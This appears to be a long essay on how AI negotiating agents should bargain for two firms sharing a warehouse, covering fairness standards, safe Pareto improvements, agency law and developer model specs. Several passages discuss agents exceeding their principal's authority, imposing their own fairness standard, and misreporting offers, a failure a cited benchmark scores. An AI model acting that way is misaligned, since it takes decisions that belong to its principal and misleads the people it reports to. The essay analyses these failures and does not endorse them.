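| A also loses other business with B worth 2 | −2 | 67% | 80% |
| A has nothing else | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| A has another partner worth 1, or an even chance that Y is still on offer | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Y is still on offer 90% of the time | 1.8 | 9% | 17% |

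Repeated dealings can raise or lower v. A quarrel over the warehouse may harm the firms' other business, which lowers v, while a reputation for refusing may make later counterparts more willing to concede, which raises it. B can do the same calculation as A, which weakens the last row's argument for trying X first. If B knows that A will come back for Y, it has little reason to concede.

B's standard counts gains over breakdown, so an outside option for A also changes which outcome meets it. If A could get 1 elsewhere, site Y would give A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 2. Equal gains would then require a lottery that picks X a third of the time, worth 2.67 to A and 1.67 to B. If A has an alternative that its agent can prove exists, the agent should mention it before considering whether to accept Y.

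### Whose losses count

If talks break down, the firms together lose 5 units compared with X, or 4 compared with Y. So if A's agent yields when B would have given way, the firms lose 1 in total, and if it refuses when B would have held out, they lose 4, although A itself loses 2 either way. An agent that wants the greatest total gain should therefore insist only if the chance that B will give way is above 80%, as calculated earlier. By the same reasoning, it should offer the toss only if the chance that B will accept is above 89%.

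The comparison follows A's standard by adding the two firms' gains, and it assumes that a unit is worth the same to both. By B's standard, the worse-off side loses 1 if the firms choose X over Y and 2 if talks break down, so the gap between the two losses is smaller. If B tripled its figures, moving from X to Y would even count as a total gain of 1. But breakdown ranks last under all of these ways of counting, because each firm prefers either site to no deal.

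Neither standard counts people outside the negotiation, though a breakdown can harm them seriously. Miettinen et al. (2019) cite Gruber and Kleiner's finding that nurses' strikes in New York State raised deaths in hospital by 18.3%. Suppose that sharing a warehouse would be worth 5 to local residents, whichever site the firms chose, because it would take vans off the road. An agent that included the residents in the total should insist on X only if B is more than 90% likely to give way.

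### How often people fail to agree

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a traffic accident, with one student suing the other for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of case material. A judge had read the same material and set an award of $30,560, which the students didn't know. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If time ran out, the judge's award applied. The results counted toward their grades.

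Before the talks, the researchers asked half of the students to list the weaknesses of their own case.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of five-minute rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's prediction of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The 4% is a single pair, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The cause of failure is clearer. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in the pairs that didn't. Each side was too hopeful about what would happen without a deal, much like the two agents who each put the other's chance of giving way at 60%.

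In related work, Babcock and her coauthors found that telling people about the bias did not reduce it. Participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Experience may not remove the bias either, since Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of it in seasoned negotiators and trial lawyers.

An earlier experiment with this kind of case found that people reached an impasse more often when they knew which side they were on. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with largely similar results. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) used a game in which failure to settle led to a strike that cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair outcome were more biased. Outside the laboratory,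 Babcock and Loewenstein documented biased views of fairness in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Babcock and colleagues say about 5% of disputes that enter the American court system end in trial, so a failure rate of 35% would be a poor guess for real disputes. But many of the rest settle late and expensively. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) cites a study of asbestos suits in which plaintiffs received only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent.

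Another difference between the accident experiment and the warehouse dispute is that the students disagreed about what a judge would decide, so at least one of them had to be wrong. A and B agree about every payoff and still disagree about which site is fair. Listing the weaknesses of A's case might remind A's agent that X leaves B with a fifth of the total gain, and so make the agent less confident that B will give way, but it would not show that either standard is mistaken.

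Other experiments come closer to a clash of standards. In a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, people judged what someone should fairly be paid for 10 hours of work when another worker had received $25 for 7 hours. Equal pay would be $25, and equal hourly pay would be about $35.70. The average answer was $35.24 among people who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker and $30.29 among those who imagined themselves as the 7-hour worker.

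Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982) had players divide lottery tickets when one player stood to win a larger cash prize than the other. They could split the tickets equally, or give more to the player with the smaller prize to equalize their expected winnings. The influence of each standard depended on what the players knew about each other's prizes, since a player who didn't know both prizes couldn't easily argue for equal expected winnings. Two AI agents that exchange full payoff figures may therefore create a disagreement about fairness that they would otherwise have avoided, although they will also find it easier to spot a good compromise.

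People may also base claims on history, custom or the status quo. For example, B might say that it served the district first and feel entitled to a nearby site whatever the payoffs. Such claims can affect a negotiation even if they have no legal force.

Bargainers can reach an impasse without being biased. In a model by the economists Birkeland and Tungodden (2014), bargainers who care enough about incompatible views of fairness may fail to agree purely on principle. A simple version for the warehouse subtracts from each firm's payoff w times the amount by which that payoff falls short of what the firm considers fair. A considers 4 fair for itself, so Y is worth 2 − 2w to it. B considers 2 fair for itself, so X is worth 1 − w to it. If w is above 1, each firm would rather have no deal than the other's site. The coin toss is worth 3 − w to A and 1.5 − 0.5w to B, so both would accept it if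 w is below 3. With any other lottery between the sites, at least one firm would start to refuse at a lower w. If w is above 3, the firms will not agree on anything, although both know that they are giving up money.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Some proposals leave each side's standard and demands unchanged and try to make a clash between them less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the main idea, the safe Pareto improvement, in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Each country can expect the same share of the territory as before, without the deaths a war would cause.

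Their formal definition concerns parties that let representatives play a game for them. Call the original game Γ and the outcome that the representatives reach Π(Γ). The parties may be unable to put probabilities on that outcome. A modified game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u lists the payoffs to the original parties and the inequality holds for each of them.

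In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries send commissions to decide whether to demand an oil-rich desert. By default, both countries raise armies, and they go to war if both demand the desert. They could instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | What commissions count without armies | What the countries really get |
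|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | (−3, −3) | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Only the first demands | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Neither demands | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The second and third columns match, so the commissions have no reason to bargain differently without armies. The countries do just as well as before if the commissions avoid a clash, and better if they clash. The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because an unarmed country that faces an army gets −5.

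The two delivery firms could do something similar without changing their views on fairness. They would tell their agents to bargain as if naming different sites were worth nothing, and would separately agree on a better outcome to use if the agents did name different sites.

But each firm would need to know that the other's agent treated a clash as worthless. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that this seems to require a lot of insight into how a representative makes decisions. They study promises that the other side can check afterwards from what happened.

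One of their methods is a token game, in which the players write down moves that mean nothing in themselves but whose combinations lead to outcomes agreed in advance. In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and a clash between their navies would give each −10. If neither sends its navy, both get 2, and if only one does, that country gets 5 and the other 0. The token game replaces every payoff x with 0.6x + 2. A clash then gives each country −4 instead of −10, no outcome gets worse for either country, and the strategic situation keeps the same structure. The countries can deliver these payoffs with lotteries over outcomes they would not normally have reached.

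This method can't help with the warehouse. A token game must replace X and Y with outcomes at least as good for both firms. Since X and Y are both Pareto-optimal, they have to stay as they are. A's payoffs of 4 and 2 must then stay the same, and the only rescaling that does this leaves a clash at 0. The firms need a way to change the clash without changing X or Y.

### Renegotiation step by step

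DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, provide one. Each side submits a computer program that can read the other side's program before it acts. Each program contains a default, which is how it would have bargained anyway. In the simplest version, renegotiation works like this:

1. The program checks whether the counterpart's program can renegotiate too. If it can't, the program plays its default.
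2. It works out what would happen if both sides played their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

For the warehouse, A's default is X and B's is Y, so the default outcome is (0, 0). Any feasible outcome with no negative payoffs improves on that. But A's program might propose (3.5, 1.1) and B's (2.1, 1.8), and the firms would again disagree about which outcome to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

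DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem of breakdown by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. The set can depend on how the other program chooses its set. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. No other outcome in the overlap is better for one side without being worse for the other. If the sets don't overlap, both programs play their defaults. The two sides have no conflict of interest over the rule, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule.

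Which outcomes a self-interested party should include depends on the lowest payoff each side gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the warehouse case, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are the lotteries between X and Y. A's lowest payoff among them is 2, at Y, and B's is 1, at X, which is what each firm would get by conceding completely to the other. Together these payoffs form the floor, (2, 1), which an equal mixture of X, Y and no deal would give.

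A's program should be willing to accept every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 2, from (2, 1) to (4, 1). By the same reasoning, B's program should accept every outcome that gives A exactly 2 and B at least 1, from (2, 1) to (2, 2). If the programs offer nothing else, (2, 1) is the only outcome in both sets.

A can safely offer its set because nothing in it gives B more than the 1 that B would get by accepting X, so B gains nothing by leaving X out of its own set. If A also offered (2.5, 1.25), B could gain an extra 0.25 by leaving X out. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule for graded concessions, which leads to the same floor when the penalty is zero.

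DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each side does at least as well, by its own estimate, if it adds its set to whatever it would otherwise have accepted. If both do so, neither ends up with less than the floor. They also show that two sides can fail to improve on the floor even if they renegotiate repeatedly. In the warehouse example, the floor gives each firm a third less than the coin toss would.

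### What the guarantee requires

The result depends on several conditions that firms' agents rarely meet today:

- each program can read the other and check how it would have responded to a different program
- both sides know all the payoffs
- they choose their programs at the same time
- they can use lotteries or other ways to fine-tune the outcome
- each is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the outcomes described above
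- if accepting more outcomes costs a side nothing on average, it accepts them

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the setting as idealized, but suggest that parties could approximate it with blockchain contracts that execute automatically, or with national climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones. However, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that being able to read a counterpart's program could make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

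The delivery firms could get part of the benefit from an ordinary contract. Before the talks, they would agree that if their agents had not settled by Friday, a notary would draw one of three slips, marked X, Y and no deal. This requires no access to anyone's code. But the draw has to be final, because the firms would want to reopen the talks if the notary drew "no deal". Because the contract would be in place during the talks, it might also change what each agent demanded.

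### Whether a softer breakdown raises demands

With the floor in place, A gets 4 from insisting on X if B gives way and 2 if B doesn't, so insisting is never worse for A than yielding. Likewise, B can insist on Y and get at least 1. If both firms reason this way, they will always insist and get (2, 1). The total is 3, less than at either site, and B gets half of what it would have had if A had yielded.

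How much this matters depends on how often the agents would have clashed anyway. Suppose that without a floor they clash in 20% of negotiations and otherwise settle on X and Y equally often, so that A gets 2.4 on average and B gets 1.2. If they bargain in the same way with the floor, the averages rise to 2.8 and 1.4. If the floor makes them more stubborn, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears when they clash 60% of the time. At lower starting rates, too, both firms gain from the floor as long as clashes do not become three times as common.

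Evidence from lawsuits suggests that lowering the cost of breakdown could make settlement less likely. Mercatus Center's *Using Neuroeconomics Experiments to Study Tort Reform* reports an experiment in which raising the cost of going to trial made settlement more likely. Attorneys who didn't bear the cost of going to court also settled less often than those who did. They won larger amounts when they settled, but their clients were worse off overall. An AI agent loses nothing itself when a deal fails, so its instructions should state what its principal would lose.

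*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) treats higher demands as an open problem. It argues that counterparts will take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. There are two candidate tests for whether this condition holds.

Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. Suppose A's agent insists on X whether or not B has signed the notary contract. It passes the first test, but it fails the second if it chose to insist only because it expected B to sign and would otherwise have proposed the coin toss. If B then doesn't sign, the prospect of a milder breakdown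 has made a full one more likely. The agenda leaves open which test counterparts should use.

It also identifies a flaw in the published procedure. As written, the program offers the floor to any counterpart that can renegotiate, including one that has become more aggressive because it expects the offer. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this, but has yet to confirm it formally. Other open questions are:

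- whether the result holds if one side commits first and tries to influence the other
- whether a counterpart that refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against anyone known to be willing
- whether the parties can manage without checking exactly how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances

A surrogate goal might avoid the last problem. A party gives its agent an additional concern, usually for something harmless, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that instead. If the other side carries out the threat, the party loses nothing it cares about. However, surrogate goals deal with deliberate threats, and neither delivery firm is threatening the other. They may also work only if the party adopts them before it makes any other commitment about how to bargain.

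The agenda warns that hasty decisions could rule out such arrangements. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. A firm could make a similar mistake by publicly instructing its agent to accept only X. The agent then couldn't take part in the notary's draw, even though A would lose nothing by it.

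Progress since April has been modest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a first report on whether current models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and a benchmark under construction for how well models reason about such improvements. It says a staff shortage is holding the work back. The center's *research overview* lists a later analysis of why an agent might decline to take part, which covers higher demands, the selection problem, and what an agent's choice might signal about its aggressiveness.

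### Ordinary ways to avoid breakdown

Two firms that can't inspect each other's agents can still use a mediator. Each agent privately tells the mediator which outcomes it would accept, and the mediator reports back only if there is an overlap. Suppose A's agent would accept any lottery worth at least 2.5 to A, and B's agent any lottery worth at least 1.4 to B. Every lottery that picks X between 25% and 60% of the time satisfies both. If there had been no overlap, neither agent would have revealed its minimum to the other. The method resembles renegotiation with sets, except that the firms rely on a trusted person instead of reading each other's code. The agents still have an incentive to overstate their minimums. If the mediator always picks the middle of the overlap, A's agent can improve its result by asking for at least 2.8, provided B's agent hasn't done something similar.

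Arbitration guarantees an outcome, and its design affects whether the parties need it. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator can impose any terms, while in final-offer arbitration the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged. Bazerman and Farber report in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* that parties settle much more often when they face final-offer arbitration. An arbitrator who can split the difference rewards extreme claims, just as a midpoint rule does. One who must choose a side gives A's agent a reason to submit the coin toss instead of X, because a moderate offer is more likely to win. In the warehouse case, even a final-offer arbitrator who chose X or Y at random with equal odds would give the firms (3, 1.5) on average, much better than the floor.

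Partial agreements can limit the loss while the main dispute continues. The firms could agree on the size of the warehouse and the rules for sharing it, and rent space at X and Y for three months each. They could also agree on how to bargain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which Alice, a contract lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print of a deal with Bob. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract, even while they still disagree about the price. This raises each party's payoff by 1 for every combination of demands they might make, including those that lead to a bad result.

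Finally, the agents can refer the dispute to their principals. A's mandate already requires its agent to do this before accepting Y. The principals can also change the terms. If the payoffs are sums of money, A can authorize the cash payment discussed earlier, which gives each firm 2.5 at site X. B should agree because it gets more than it would at Y. For A, referring the dispute is better than yielding if the delay costs it less than 0.5. If A's agent thinks B would give way 60% of the time, insisting on X is worth 2.4 on average, so referring the dispute is better than insisting only if the delay costs A less than 0.1.

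## Whether the agent may concede without the principal's authorization

Under the mandate described earlier, A's agent needs A's permission to accept anything worth less than 3 to A, including site Y, which is worth 2. Suppose A lowers that threshold to 1.5, so the agent may accept Y alone. B's agent then writes into the draft contract that the firms chose Y because shared projects should favor whichever side gains less. A never mentioned fairness when it set the threshold. Whether A's agent may sign depends on whether a fairness standard is another term of the deal, a value that belongs to the principal, or something the agent itself owes the other side.

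### A standard as one more term

If a fairness standard is only a contract term, the agent may agree to it without asking A. A warehouse contract has dozens of terms that A has never thought about, such as who repairs the roof and how much notice a firm must give before it leaves. A uses an agent so that it doesn't have to think about them. By setting a minimum payoff, A has told the agent that it will accept any mixture of terms that reaches the minimum, including one that concedes on fairness. The minimum would be of little use if the agent needed A's consent to the reasoning behind each concession.

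This view also fits how people talk when they bargain. A purchasing manager who says "fair enough" and pays the asking price has not changed her employer's view of what is fair, and nobody would expect the employer to approve the remark. The view also gives B some security, because B can check a price or a location but has no way to check which principles A's agent had permission to endorse.

These arguments are strongest when the agent accepts site Y and concedes nothing else. They are weaker when the concession affects something other than the deal A had in mind when setting the minimum.

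### A standard as the principal's own value

Suppose B's sentence is a promise that the firms will use B's standard to choose every later shared site, and A expects to be in B's position at half of those sites. On the earlier figures, A's standard is worth an average of 2.5 per site to A, the coin toss 2.25 and B's standard 2. A's losses from the promise equal its gain from the warehouse after four sites if the firms would otherwise have used A's standard, and after eight if they would otherwise have tossed a coin each time.

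The promise could also benefit A. If A were in B's position at three quarters of the later sites, A's own standard would give it an average of only 1.75, while B's would still give it 2. The agent can't tell whether the promise would benefit A without a forecast of A's future business, which a minimum payoff for one warehouse doesn't provide.

A may also hold its standard for reasons other than profit. It could be a cooperative whose members voted to seek the greatest total gain in all their dealings. An agent can compare 2 with 1.5, but it can't tell whether the members would give up a rule they voted for in exchange for 2.

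Many principals have no such rule, though. The climate survey described earlier suggests that parties tend to favor the standards that burden them least. A firm that chose its principle to win site X would trade it for something better, so for that firm the standard is a negotiable term. But the agent can't decide on A's behalf that A's standard is negotiable by assuming that A was never sincere.

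### Fairness the agent owes the counterpart

Lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether a negotiator has duties of fairness to the other side. In *A Causerie on Lawyers' Ethics in Negotiation* (1975), Alvin Rubin, a federal judge in Louisiana, proposed that a lawyer should negotiate honestly and in good faith, and should not accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other party. He argued that lawyers belong to a profession with public obligations that a client's wishes don't override.

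Charles Fried defended the opposite emphasis in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), comparing the lawyer to a friend who may put one person's interests ahead of everyone else's. James J. White's *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980) raised more practical objections to a duty of fairness. Negotiations happen in private, so such a duty is hard to enforce. Lawyers in different places and fields of practice also have different ideas of acceptable bargaining, and every negotiator tries to mislead the other side about how far their own side would go.

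The American Bar Association sided largely with the critics. A 1980 draft of its Model Rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation, but the association dropped that requirement before adopting the rules in 1983. It kept a narrower one, Rule 4.1, which forbids lawyers from making false statements of material fact to others.

Rubin's version of the duty rules out extreme results but does not settle a dispute between two respectable standards, so it would not help A's agent choose between the sites. Site X gives B a fifth of the total gain, but B is still better off than with no deal and understands what it is accepting. The duty would matter if B's agent misplaced a decimal point and offered to pay for the whole building.

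A stronger version would have the agent apply its own view of fairness to every deal, making it more like an arbitrator whom neither firm had chosen. AI agents raise a further problem because one developer's model may represent both sides in many negotiations. If the model were built to prefer equal gains, the developer would in effect have settled the dispute between A and B, and thousands of others like it.

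*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues, in the context of website access, that an authorized delegate exercises an entitlement its principal already holds and needs no entitlement of its own. Applied to bargaining, the same reasoning would let A's agent argue for A's idea of fairness, or accept B's with A's permission, but would give the agent no independent say in which standard to adopt.

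### Actual authority and the agent's duties

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes it to act that way. This authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

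Given A's threshold of 1.5, the agent can reasonably believe that A would accept site Y. The threshold is much weaker evidence that A wants to use B's standard for later sites. B's agent might reply that A needs to make the promise to get the warehouse, since B won't sign without it. But by that argument, an agent could promise anything a stubborn counterpart demanded, as long as the promise concerned some other project.

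The Restatement also lists duties that apply even when the agent has authority:

- **Loyalty.** The agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship.
- **Obedience.** It must stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions.
- **Information.** It must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties.

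An agent can satisfy one of these duties and fail another. If A's agent accepts Y at once when B would have agreed to the coin toss, the contract binds A, but the agent has served A badly. Liu's benchmark for AI negotiators scores the two kinds of failure separately. It counts closing a deal without the principal's required approval as a breach of authority, and it has a separate measure of how much of the available gain the agent obtained.

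None of these duties requires the agent to maximize the principal's profit. Loyalty means serving the principal's benefit, and a principal can have objectives other than profit. If A has told its agent to seek the greatest total gain for both sides, an agent that secretly bargains for A's profit alone disobeys A, even if A ends up richer.

The rules for lawyers are more specific about who decides. Model Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle, and to consult the client about how to pursue the client's objectives. The official comment adds that lawyers usually defer to clients about concern for third persons whom the case might harm, which supports the view that the client chooses how generous to be. Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients informed. Its comment says that a lawyer must promptly tell the client about a settlement offer unless the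 client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to accept or reject it.

This exception partly supports treating a standard as a term. A client can approve a range of outcomes in advance, and the lawyer can then settle within it. But if B adds a promise about later sites, the offer is no longer the kind A approved.

The rules also apply to refusals. A lawyer who accepts or rejects a settlement without the client's authority makes a decision that belongs to the client. Discussions of fairness concessions tend to overlook this and assume that only yielding needs permission. If A's agent refuses Y to discourage later counterparts, it gives up 2 of A's money, and a minimum payoff of 1.5 doesn't obviously authorize that. The graded methods described earlier, in which the agent accepts Y half the time or agrees to a lottery that may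 end in no deal, need authorization for the same reason.

### Who is bound when the agent is software

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A program is not a legal person and can't be an agent in the legal sense, so it owes A no legally enforceable duty of loyalty. Any claims A has are against the people or companies that built, sold or configured the program.

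A program can still bind A. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act bars courts from rejecting a contract merely because electronic agents took part in forming it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the party to be bound.

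The result may be harsher for A than if it had sent a human. When a human agent exceeds its actual authority, the principal can escape the contract unless it gave the counterpart reason to believe that the agent had authority, or later approves the deal. If a program is merely A's instrument, B can argue that A signed whatever the program signed. A private instruction to the software would then protect A less than the same instruction to an employee.

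The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) addresses part of this problem, though it takes effect only where countries enact it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But B could not rely on an action that A could not reasonably have expected if B knew or should have known that A didn't expect it. If A's agent promised B every later site, and B could see that this was out of character, B might not be able to enforce the promise. This exception would be unlikely to cover a concession of Site Y alone.

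Payment companies have addressed the question by giving the counterpart proof of what the user authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses cryptographically signed digital mandates. A user can sign a mandate for specific goods at a specific price, or sign conditions in advance so that an agent can buy while the user is away. Merchants and payment companies can then check the signature.

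Such mandates suit purchases at a posted price better than they suit bargaining. If B could see from A's signed mandate that A's minimum was 1.5, B would have little reason to offer more. Liu tested such a disclosure with a simple rule-based agent facing a scripted counterpart that exploits whatever it learns. Adding one sentence that stated the agent's reservation value reduced its share of the available gain from 70% to zero. A bargaining mandate should therefore prove that the agent may sign the final contract without revealing which other contracts it could have signed.

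### What developers tell their models

Software has no legal duties of its own, so the developer's instructions partly serve the purpose that agency law serves for humans. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, includes an example almost identical to the warehouse situation, in which Claude negotiates for a person against another AI agent that represents someone else and may itself be Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party "without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude should also be courteous to the other agent if it is courteous in return, but need not follow its instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it proves hostile. This January 2026 version still appeared to be current in late November.

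Claude's constitution leaves an agent some room to consider the counterpart's welfare. It distinguishes the people Claude acts for from the people whose interests Claude should give weight to, and it puts third parties in the second group. A's agent could therefore tell A that site X leaves B with little, but it could not accept site Y for B's sake. Under the constitution, Claude should also basically never lie to anyone it deals with, although it may keep its opinions to itself. So A's agent may decline to say whether it finds B's standard persuasive, but it may not pretend to hold egalitarian views.

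According to the document, when a mandate doesn't mention fairness, Claude should look for the deeper aims behind the request and the unstated standards the person would expect it to respect. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want. It should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but not check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

Anthropic also uses the word "principal" for itself and for operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. An online marketplace could therefore instruct its negotiating agents to propose equal gains in every deal. A firm that used the marketplace would then have an agent that already followed B's standard, and the firm might not know it. The document says that operators can't override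 some of the things users are entitled to, but it doesn't discuss this case.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addressed authority more directly. It required the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The assistant had to stay within that scope even if exceeding it seemed best for the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compared this to a consultant working under a scope of work, and allowed the agreement to be implicit. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant lists its assumptions, including a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. A's agent could likewise list its assumptions about fairness and ask A to correct them before the talks begin.

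The same text told the assistant to pursue only the goals its instructions entail, and specifically not to enforce morality, so an agent could not impose its own standard on both firms. The text also gave outside content no authority by default, so A's agent could consider B's argument for Y but could not treat it as permission to accept.

When instructions were unclear, the assistant was to assume that the user had the preferences of a reasonable person, including a weak preference for kindness. An agent could have applied this assumption to a mandate that didn't mention concessions, and declined to press B for the last fraction of a unit.

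OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and reorganized it around five core values on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the reorganized version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, but notes that OpenAI removed language about kindness, which leaves less support for reading generosity into a mandate that doesn't mention it. OpenAI also moved the rules on controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override.

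Under a quoted passage on predicting what people want, the model may raise considerations that the user has overlooked and help the user think them through, but it must not treat its forecast of the user's decision as a decision already made. This is in slight tension with agency law, where a reasonable belief about the principal's wishes creates authority. The two are consistent if that belief must rest on something the principal, A, has communicated. For example, if A has approved three equal-gains deals with other partners this year, its agent has evidence of what A wants, whereas a calculation that a firm like A would probably agree is only a forecast.

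### How delegation changes what people take

Experiments suggest that principals may stay silent about fairness for reasons other than indifference, which strengthens the case for asking them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people repeatedly decide how much money to share with a recipient, who had no say. Some made the decision themselves, and others hired agents to make it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

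The principals could choose agents who shared little instead of ordering anyone to be selfish, so agents who wanted to be hired had a reason to share little. Principal and agent could each feel that the other was partly responsible. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found in *Shifting the Blame* that observers partly accept this. When one person delegated an unfair decision to another, the people it hurt directed most of their punishment at the delegate.

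AI agents may make such evasion easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. Participants cheated less when they reported the rolls themselves than when they could give a machine a general goal, such as favoring profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie.

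The recipients in the sharing experiments could not refuse, but B can, so A's agent can't leave B with nothing. The experiments are still relevant to how an agent should interpret its principal's silence. A manager who says only "get us the best deal you can" may be leaving the agent to do something she would hesitate to do in person. If the agent asks her whether to hold out for X, and she knows what that would leave B, she has to make the choice herself. She may not welcome this, and some principals will prefer an agent that doesn't ask.

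### Four mandates for the warehouse

**The mandate states only a minimum payoff.** A tells its agent to accept anything worth at least 1.5. The agent may accept site Y alone once it has reasonably tried to get something better. It may also accept the coin toss, since both results exceed the minimum. The agent should try to keep B's sentence out of the contract, or replace it with one stating that the firms have chosen site Y and that each keeps its own view of how to choose between sites. Agreeing to this loses B nothing under the warehouse deal. If B insists on a promise about later sites, the agent needs A's consent, even though Y is still worth 2.

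**The mandate names a standard.** A tells its agent to settle on the site with the greatest total gain. Taken literally, this lets the agent accept X but not Y, yet A's standard ranks Y, with a total of 4, well above breakdown. If A cares about the total, it would probably accept Y as a last resort, but if it wants to build a reputation for firmness, accepting Y would defeat the purpose. The agent should find out A's reason before it has to choose between Y and breakdown.

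A standard can also work against the firm that named it. Suppose a new survey lowers X's worth to A from 4 to 2.5. The total at X is now 3.5, so Y is now the choice under A's standard, although A would do better at X. The agent has authority to accept Y, but it should first tell A about the survey, because A may not have expected its standard to cost it money.

**The mandate does not cover concessions, and the agent can reach A.** A has asked only for a good shared site. The agent should ask before conceding, unless the delay would hurt A more than the risk of a mistake. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that A would approve Y, which is worth 2 to A, and that signing against A's wishes would leave A worse off by 2 than no deal. Signing without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Asking first and signing only with approval has an expected value of 0.8 × 2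 = 1.6, so asking is better if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.4.

The question to A should accurately describe the current offer, what the agent expects if it refuses, and whether the contract would record B's principle. Liu's benchmark counts it as a misreport when an agent asks its principal to approve an amount that the counterpart hasn't offered. One question can also cover later deals, such as whether the agent may accept equal gains whenever less than a certain sum is at stake. OpenAI warned in 2025 that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to approving all of them. The agent would learn little about what A considers fair from an approval given out of habit.

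**The mandate doesn't cover this and the agent can't reach A.** B's offer expires tonight and A's managers are on a plane. The table uses the same figures but varies how much A loses, compared with no deal, if the agent signs and A disapproves. That loss could be small if A can easily leave the warehouse, or large if the lease is long or the contract commits A to B's standard.

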